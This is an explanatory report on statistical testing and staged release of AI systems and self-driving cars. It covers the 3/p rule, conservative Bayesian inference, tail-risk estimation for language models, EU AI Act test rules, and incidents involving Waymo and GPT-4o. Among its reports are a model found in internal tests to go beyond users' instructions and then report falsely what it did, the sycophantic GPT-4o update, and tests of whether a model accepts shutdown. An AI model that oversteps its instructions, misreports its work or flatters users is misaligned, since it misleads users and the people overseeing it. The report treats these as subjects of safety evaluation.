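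A developer willing to accept a 5 per cent chance of an accident in each stage could therefore follow 1,000 trips with 3,000 and then 12,000. A larger fleet reaches each limit sooner, since 3,000 trips take a month at 100 a day but three days at 1,000 a day. Bishop and colleagues use this relationship to control how quickly a fleet grows.

The result depends heavily on the initial confidence. Lowering it from 90 to 50 per cent raises the highest chance of an accident in an equally long next stage from 2.6 to 17 per cent. The initial figure must come from earlier evidence, such as simulation and track tests, and assessors may disagree about it. Bishop and colleagues reduce the problem by asking assessors for only a few such judgements and calculating the most pessimistic result consistent with them.

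The method also assumes that every trip carries the same risk, independent of other trips. That is more plausible for a driverless crane in a factory than for a car on public roads. If the next stage adds freeways or a new city, a record of safe driving on familiar streets no longer supports the calculation. A software update causes the same problem, although Salako and Muhammad cite later work that lets assessors carry over some of the earlier evidence when they can argue that the update is an improvement. In the simple example, one accident caused by a fault would show that the car was not fault-free, and the assessor would have to start again.

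### A model that failed before release

A staged release works only if the developer is willing to stop it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release on 28 September after internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which carried the news from Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

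IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. A user who receives a false report may not notice that the model overstepped. A pilot might also have missed some incidents if its monitors had relied on the model's own reports.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, after doing better than an older model in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks. Its good results could not replace tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can check whether a company followed its acceptance criterion only if the company publishes the criterion before the results.

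### EU rules for tests on real people

In the European Union, the law sets conditions for pilots of "high-risk" AI systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* covers tests that take place before a system goes on sale and outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a test scheme under official supervision. Originally it covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. Amendments in 2026 extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and lifts. The main conditions are:

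- **Plan.** The developer writes a plan that sets out the aims, methods, places, participants, duration and monitoring.
- **Approval.** The national authority approves the test and the plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat them as approved, unless national law rules this out.
- **Registration.** The developer registers the test in an EU database and, under the EU AI Act's *Annex IX*, keeps the details up to date. Tests in policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see.
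- **Consent.** Participants give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without a reason. Police tests can skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved.
- **Reversibility.** People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions.
- **Time limit.** The test lasts at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why.

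The developer must report serious incidents and must suspend or end the test if it cannot fix the problem at once. The developer is also liable for any damage, and inspectors may arrive unannounced.

Penda's assistant would probably meet the reversibility condition, since clinicians could overrule it. The consent condition would be harder to meet. The first Kenyan study relied on a general form that patients had already signed, whereas the later trial asked each patient for consent.

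The time limit restricts what a pilot can measure. A developer would need about 3,100 consenting participants every day to distinguish a failure rate of 0.04 per cent from one of 0.03 per cent within a year.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although the 2026 amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The amendments also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, trains and aircraft. Before developers can run tests under Article 60a in a country, its government must adopt its own framework and notify the European Commission.

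Under Article 60a, the developer and the authority have to agree on the plan, so silence does not count as approval. Article 60's rules on consent, oversight, incidents and time limits also apply, but its rules on registration and reversibility do not. Reversibility would be hard to guarantee for a car, because a manoeuvre such as pulling out in front of a lorry cannot be undone.

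## How much testing a rare failure requires

Pilots and replays often end without a serious failure. Such a result rules out only failure rates above a certain level, which falls as the number of trials increases.

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. If the uses are independent, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

When this chance is below 5 per cent, n successes in a row would be surprising for a model that fails at rate p. Statisticians then say that the test rules out p, and anything higher, with 95 per cent confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

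n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The stopping rule for road tests in ISO 21448 comes from the same calculation. For 99 per cent confidence, the number rises to 4.6/p.

Take a chatbot that deletes the wrong file once in ten million conversations. The chance that a million test conversations include at least one such mistake is

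1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%,

so the testers would miss it more than nine times out of ten. They would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the chatbot then handles 100 million conversations a day, it will delete the wrong file about ten times a day.

A test can tolerate a few failures if it is long enough:

| Failures in the test | Trials needed to rule out p with 95% confidence |
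|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p |
| 1 | 4.7/p |
| 2 | 6.3/p |
| 5 | 10.5/p |
| 10 | 17.0/p |

As with any acceptance criterion, testers have to choose a row before they start.

A model also needs a failure rate far below the limit, p, to pass reliably. If its rate is half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent.

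### Proving that a car is safe by driving it

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' fatality rate is no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death.

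That is the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to measure their failure rate to within 20 per cent, and to show that it is 20 per cent lower than the human rate:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
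| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, if that is true | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because the precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 events, and 96 deaths at the human rate correspond to 8.8 billion miles. In the third row, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

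A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. A fleet of 2,500 would cut those times to six months and 20 years, but testing that many cars on public roads would expose people to much the same risks as releasing them.

The human benchmark also changes over time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and RAND later put it at 1.12 for 2015. The slight rise after 2013 would shorten the test required by the 3/p rule from 275 to about 267 million miles, because a worse human record is easier to match.

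Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish how deadly a car is before its release. They recommended other methods, including simulation and pilot studies, and regulations that can change as evidence comes in. A developer can realistically measure how often a car crashes overall, but a car that seldom crashes may still have unusually deadly crashes.

The argument is older than self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, made it about software that people's lives depend on. Flight-critical parts of an airliner were supposed to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this takes 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying.

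Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year about software that needs what they called ultra-high dependability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

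Butler and Finelli also rejected reliability growth models as a shortcut. These models fit a curve to the falling number of failures as engineers fix faults, then extend the curve into the future. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several of them to 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test cars. In a longer paper, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider these forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. As a car improves, its safety driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so a fall in takeovers can partly reflect missed dangers.

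### Three assumptions behind the count

The 3/p rule assumes that the test inputs resemble real ones, that the trials are independent, and that the model stays the same. If any of these assumptions is false, even a long test can be nearly useless.

Suppose the chatbot deletes the wrong file in 1 of every 1,000 conversations in Welsh and never in any other language. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is in Welsh, the overall failure rate is one in ten million. Testers who suspect a problem with Welsh need only about 3,000 Welsh conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, but they would never see it in 30 million conversations in other languages.

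Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 30 million test conversations come in batches of 100 near-copies, and the chatbot gets each batch either entirely right or entirely wrong, the test contains only 300,000 independent trials. The test's chance of revealing the one-in-ten-million failure drops from 95 to 3 per cent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why real failures cluster. For example, a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes, and one failure can corrupt a program's memory and lead to more. They found that an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent can lose confidence in the system as a test goes on without a failure. A very long run of successes may mean that failures are rare, but it may also mean that the system has stayed in easy conditions.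 In some cases, a test with a few failures would give the assessor more confidence than a test with none.

The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy for products that change often. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would have to run the same software for 12.5 years to collect 275 million miles of valid evidence. A serious failure during the test would normally lead to a fix, and strictly speaking the count would restart at zero, because the earlier miles were driven with different software.

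Zhao, Salako and colleagues discuss when an assessor can keep some of the old evidence. If a car has a separate, unchanging safety system that prevents most accidents, small updates to the driving software may hardly affect the overall accident rate. But the updated software may still make new mistakes that the safety system handles less well. After a major update or a move to another country, the assessor has to state how the new failure rate relates to the old one.

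For instance, an assessor may believe with 95 per cent probability that the old version meets the limit, and with 90 per cent probability that the update made it no worse. In the worst case the two doubts add up to 15 per cent, so before testing, the new version has at least an 85 per cent probability of meeting the limit. That saves a lot of testing, but the assessor needs separate evidence for the 90 per cent figure. A developer could get some by running both versions on the same recorded inputs, although this can miss very rare failures.

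### Using evidence from before the test

The 3/p rule leaves out everything the developer learned before the first trial, for example from simulation or from proofs about parts of the system. Its "95 per cent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above p would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe.

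Bayesian inference does produce such a probability. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few people could justify a full prior, which has to specify, for example, whether a rate of one in 40 million is more likely than one in 50 million, and by how much. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on such details.

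Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. In the version that Zhao, Robu and colleagues use, the assessor mainly has to state a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding target ε. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method picks the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. For a test without failures, this worst-case prior puts probability θ exactly on ε and the rest just above the limit p, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

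θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

To reach a required confidence c, the assessor needs about

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

trials. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with a target death rate one-hundredth of the human rate. They report the results for priors of 10 and 90 per cent, and the formula gives the other two:

| Prior probability that the car meets the target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers |
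|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts by giving the vehicle an even chance of being safe enough needs almost the same mileage as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. A more sceptical assessor needs more, and a more confident one needs much less. An assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs no road test at all, because the required confidence comes entirely from the prior.

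The method therefore requires a prior that other people will accept. Before any driving on public roads, the assessor in this example would have to be 90 per cent sure that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop, could support this belief, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. A chatbot's closest equivalent is a filter on its answers, but the filter is often a learned model too. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the original target, however long the test.

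The same worst-case reasoning underlies confidence bootstrapping, which developers can use to decide how fast to widen a release.

Salako and Muhammad warn that conservative Bayesian inference can still be too optimistic if a driving log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. This missing detail can greatly change the result after one failure, though it has no effect if the software never fails.

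Suppose the evidence before the test is consistent with good software that produces only false alarms and practically never misses a danger. If the log records a miss, software of that kind could not have caused it, and the assessor's confidence collapses. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor can still assume it was a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that, in the worst case, no number of further successes would restore the assessor's confidence after a recorded miss, whereas a finite number would after an unspecified failure.

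The gap is smaller if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, but it is still large. In one example, the software fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as one who does not know the type. These numbers are far beyond any practical test, and the targets behind them are illustrative, but the error is dangerous because it leads to too little testing. The assessor can avoid it by repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence that results.

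### Testing a version that fails more often

Importance sampling, which speeds up simulated driving tests by making rare events more common and correcting for this afterwards, also works for language models. The testers build an altered version that misbehaves more often, draw k answers from it, and estimate the original's failure rate for a given prompt as

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered version gives it. A failing answer that the altered version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

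Imagine a shop's chatbot that occasionally wishes customers a merry Christmas in July, using one of two wordings. The testers draw 500 answers from an altered version that does so half the time:

| Wording | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered version | Weight | Typical number in 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Merry Christmas" | 0.00006 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 100 |
| "Happy Christmas" | 0.00004 | 0.3 | 0.000133 | 150 |

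The estimate is (100 × 0.0003 + 150 × 0.000133) / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. If the testers had taken the 500 answers from the original model, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing no Christmas greeting. Real answers are longer and more varied, but testers can calculate the probability of each one by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn.

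The method works badly if the altered version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original also says "Season's greetings" in 1 of 20,000 answers, while the altered version says it in only one of a million. Each such answer then has a weight of 50. The estimates are still right on average, but almost every test of 500 answers will miss this wording and give too low an estimate. The rare test that includes it will add 50 / 500 = 0.1 to its estimate and put the failure rate at about 10 per cent, which is too high.

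Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this problem by keeping their altered versions close to the originals. They tested five small open-weight models on 313 requests that a model should refuse. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, in tests on two models with 20 questions for each behaviour.

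Testing a model on one answer per request can miss most of the requests it sometimes fails on. When Angell and colleagues took only the most probable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on 1.6 per cent of requests. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama failed at least once on 74 per cent of them and Qwen on 64 per cent.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. At a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one failure on average, so it provides only a very rough benchmark. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose samples contained no failures. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, too low for any ordinary test to check.

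Importance sampling has other drawbacks. Angell and colleagues' technique requires access to the model's internal parameters, which most outside evaluators don't have. It also relies on another model to judge the answers, and one wrong judgement can distort the result if the answer has a large weight. Each estimate also applies to one exact prompt. Rewording a request without changing its meaning sometimes changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

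Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the need for internal access by approaching a rare failure in steps. To study excessively long answers, for example, a tester can find the length that only a tenth of answers exceed. The tester then generates variations on the prompts behind those answers, keeps the longest tenth of the new answers, and repeats the process. Four such steps reach answers with a probability of

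0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000.

Eshra and colleagues applied the method to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 answers for an estimate. A computer generates the prompts from random numbers, and they look nothing like ordinary questions. The results can help developers compare models under identical conditions, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

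### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that making failures common can itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. Testers can instead measure how close a model comes to failing on ordinary test inputs, then use the worst results to estimate the worst result after release. The estimate uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

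Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed this method for language models. Every message has some probability p of producing a failure, even if the model answers it correctly almost every time. In the Christmas example, a message that mentions snow might have a higher probability than one about a refund. The researchers turn each probability into a score,

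ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They assume that among the highest scores, the share S of messages with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast is Q, the score that only one message in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

−ln n = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(ln n + b) / a.

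Jones and colleagues print the last formula with the sign of b reversed, as −(ln n − b) / a. Schwarzer and Niekum give it correctly.

Suppose a test of 1,000 messages to the shop's chatbot gives a = −11.51 and b = −23.03. The forecasts are:

| One message in | Exceeds the score | Which means a failure probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
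| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the test. By this estimate, the riskiest of 100,000 messages will produce a Christmas greeting about 7 per cent of the time. Reversing the sign of b gives 95 per cent. That formula would have made the published forecasts badly wrong, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 messages would be. In their main tests on Claude models, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. If that share refers to the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 per cent were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The new method's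 forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

To save computation, these tests used the probability of one specific answer as a stand-in for the probability of any failure. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each message, which is closer to real use. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, and in three-quarters of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst message would cause a failure more than half the time.

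They also asked a model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept a change that temporarily shut it down, and varied the instructions it received beforehand. They forecast the model's highest probability of choosing the unwanted answer, with an average error of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where that probability had stayed below 50 per cent throughout the test, the average error was 14 points, not much better than the simpler method's 18.

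Repeated sampling can cancel much of the reduction in testing that the forecast offers. A developer who takes 100 answers to each of 1,000 messages generates 100,000 answers, enough to try 100,000 different messages once each. The forecast is useful when it covers far more than 100,000 messages, but Jones and colleagues never tested it on deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 messages to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

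Importance sampling can reduce the computation needed to measure each message. Angell and colleagues used it on 7,725 reworded requests and showed that results from 30 per cent of them reliably predicted the worst risk among the rest. This extrapolation is much shorter, since the predicted set is little more than twice as large as the measured one.

Schwarzer and Niekum examined why forecasts go wrong. One cause is chance variation in which messages end up in the test. The highest scores may also follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, if the test lacks a rare, risky kind of message, like the Welsh conversations, the forecast is too low.

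The same kind of error occurred with real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from the public WildChat collection and measured how likely each was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the highest probability was too low, in one example by a factor of about 60.

One proposal is to train the model so that its riskiest responses follow the line the forecast relies on, instead of changing the forecasting method. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and most test sets lacked the rare messages most likely to make it reveal the password. This training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, and made leaks much less likely.

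Such training needs safeguards. Without any, the forecasts improved partly because training made the model worse, raising its highest probability of revealing the password from about 11 per cent to more than 50. The researchers prevented this by blocking changes that would raise the risk. Training also ruined the models' replies in the first attempts with the toxic messages. A gentler version of the training left the replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of messages, but the squared error fell only about threefold. The method also requires a large training set of messages, so it mainly suits developers who need many forecasts.

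Distribution shift is a greater problem for extrapolating to the worst failure than for estimating an average failure rate. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases in a large enough deployment. So even if this month's messages closely resemble last month's, a developer can't assume that last month's forecast of the worst failure still holds.

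## Failures that no test was designed to find

Testers can forecast how often a rare failure will happen only if somebody has defined that failure. To estimate how often a chatbot deletes the wrong file, for example, they can use the 3/p rule to work out how many conversations they need, then count the wrong deletions. A kind of failure that nobody has thought of has no test or acceptance criterion, so it can happen during a test without anyone noticing, and running the test for longer may not help.

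A danger missing from a developer's test plan may still be well known to other people, or even to the developer's own staff.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When the software has low confidence that the car may go, the car sends a confirmation request to a remote agent and waits for the reply.

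The cars handled most junctions well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that signals started failing around noon but caused its cars no notable trouble until about 5 pm. Requests for confirmation then rose far above normal, the agents answering them fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

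Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and in more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stationary Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

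A small calculation shows how this can happen. Its numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published the real ones. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, complained that the company left out both the number of requests and the response times. Suppose that:

- 800 cars share 20 agents.
- Each request takes an agent two minutes, so together the agents can answer 600 an hour.
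- Each car normally asks for help once every four hours.
- In a blackout, each affected car also meets ten dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at one of them.

| Situation | Requests per hour | Share of the agents' capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 33% |
| Blackout affecting 80 cars | 280 | 47% |
| Blackout affecting all 800 cars | 1,000 | 167% |

Each affected car behaves the same way in both blackouts. One extra request an hour from each car is harmless, and probably wise, unless the blackout affects more than 400 cars. Requests then arrive faster than the agents can answer them, and a queue builds up.

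The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. In the large blackout each moving car sends 1.25 requests an hour, so the agents can keep up with 600 / 1.25 = 480 moving cars. The other 320 stand still, waiting an average of 320 / 600 of an hour, or 32 minutes. If congestion makes the junctions harder to judge and each request takes three minutes, the agents can answer only 400 an hour, so 480 cars stand still, waiting an average of 72 minutes.

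The example has 40 cars per agent, which is close to the real ratio. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. The example leaves out agents who normally help cars in other cities, though they could presumably have taken some of San Francisco's requests.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. More tests of single cars at dark signals would have added to the 7,000 successes without revealing the problem. A pilot would have missed it too, because a small fleet can't overload the agents. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

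Waymo would have had to test the whole service to find this failure, for example by simulating the fleet, the agents and the hotline with a third of the city's traffic signals out. A tabletop exercise, in which staff and city officials talk through an imagined emergency, would have been cheaper. San Francisco now wants regulators to require such exercises. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

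In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith calls the conditions foreseeable and recalls having already called, with a colleague, for emergency plans that covered "overwhelmed remote assistants".

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that the company can now also tell its cars about a regional outage, so they don't have to ask for help at dark traffic signals. That should prevent another such backlog. It would help less in an earthquake that blocked roads and cut off mobile networks, since the message might not reach the cars. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

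### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo already knew about the failure that took its cars off the freeways in November 2026. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the company expands in stages, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads. Its cars still drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

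*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Another car tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*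 (2026) says the department cited the earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which had not stopped the incursions. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November it still had no final fix to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

The recall report, dated 2 July, describes the new software but not how Waymo tested it. A good test would have used closures that the engineers had not studied while writing the update, with different signs, cones and lighting. It would also have combined the closures with other hazards, such as a slow lorry in the open lane. A test with only cones will not reveal whether the software wrongly prioritises avoiding the lorry over staying out of the closed lane.

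At least 15 of the 24 incidents listed in the two recalls happened on three days. All the cars run nearly the same software, so every car that passes a confusing closure can make the same mistake. A fleet can therefore drive for weeks without trouble and then fail several times in one night.

In September, before the latest incidents, Waymo announced that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure of 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers. The size of the benefit depends on the method of comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for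 Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's record and California's order are compatible. The 82 per cent figure is for injury crashes, and the cars that entered closed lanes injured nobody. Even if all 24 incidents had ended in an injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen only from about 185 to 209, which is still 80 per cent below the human figure. But 24 crashes in construction zones would be unacceptable.

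An average over 271 million miles is therefore the wrong measure for this hazard. Regulators would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. California could accept that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers overall and still ban them from freeways while allowing them on city streets.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI said it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

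OpenAI explained in early May that it had tested the update in several ways. Offline tests, which use stored prompts, looked good, and the small group of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against these few testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

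OpenAI had already published rules requiring its models to avoid sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk. But none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

A larger A/B test would not have exposed the update's sycophancy. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the influences that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like being flattered, at least at first, so an A/B test that measures whether users like the answers can count flattery as an improvement, just as the new reward can. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result.

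A metamorphic test could have revealed the problem, because it needs no agreed right answer. Testers could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. The model's assessment should stay the same. If the old version rated the plan higher as the user's own work in 10 of 200 pairs and the new version did so in 60, chance could not explain the difference. A team could build such a test in a day or two once somebody had suggested looking for flattery.

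OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.

### Looking for hazards before testing

Structured hazard analysis is a way to work out what could go wrong before anyone writes a test. One widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. It has four steps:

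1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or blocked ambulances, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations.
3. For each control action, they ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the third step, analysts go through four standard possibilities. For a remote agent who confirms that a car may cross a dark junction, the results might be:

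| Possibility | What could follow |
|---|---|
| The agent gives no confirmation | The car stays where it is and blocks the road |
| The agent gives it when crossing is unsafe | The car drives into other traffic |
| The agent gives it too early or too late | The car holds up an ambulance, or sets off after the traffic has changed |
| The confirmation stays in force too long or ends too soon | The car keeps going after a police officer has signalled it to stop, or halts halfway across |

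The fourth step is to work out why an agent might answer too late. Possible causes include a slow network and a sudden rush of requests, and the second leads directly to a test of what happens when a whole district loses power. This hazard can arise without any equipment breaking, so an analysis that considered only broken parts could miss it.

The same questions apply to GPT-4o, where users' ratings partly control the training. Analysts who asked when a thumbs-up could be harmful might well have thought of users rewarding flattery.

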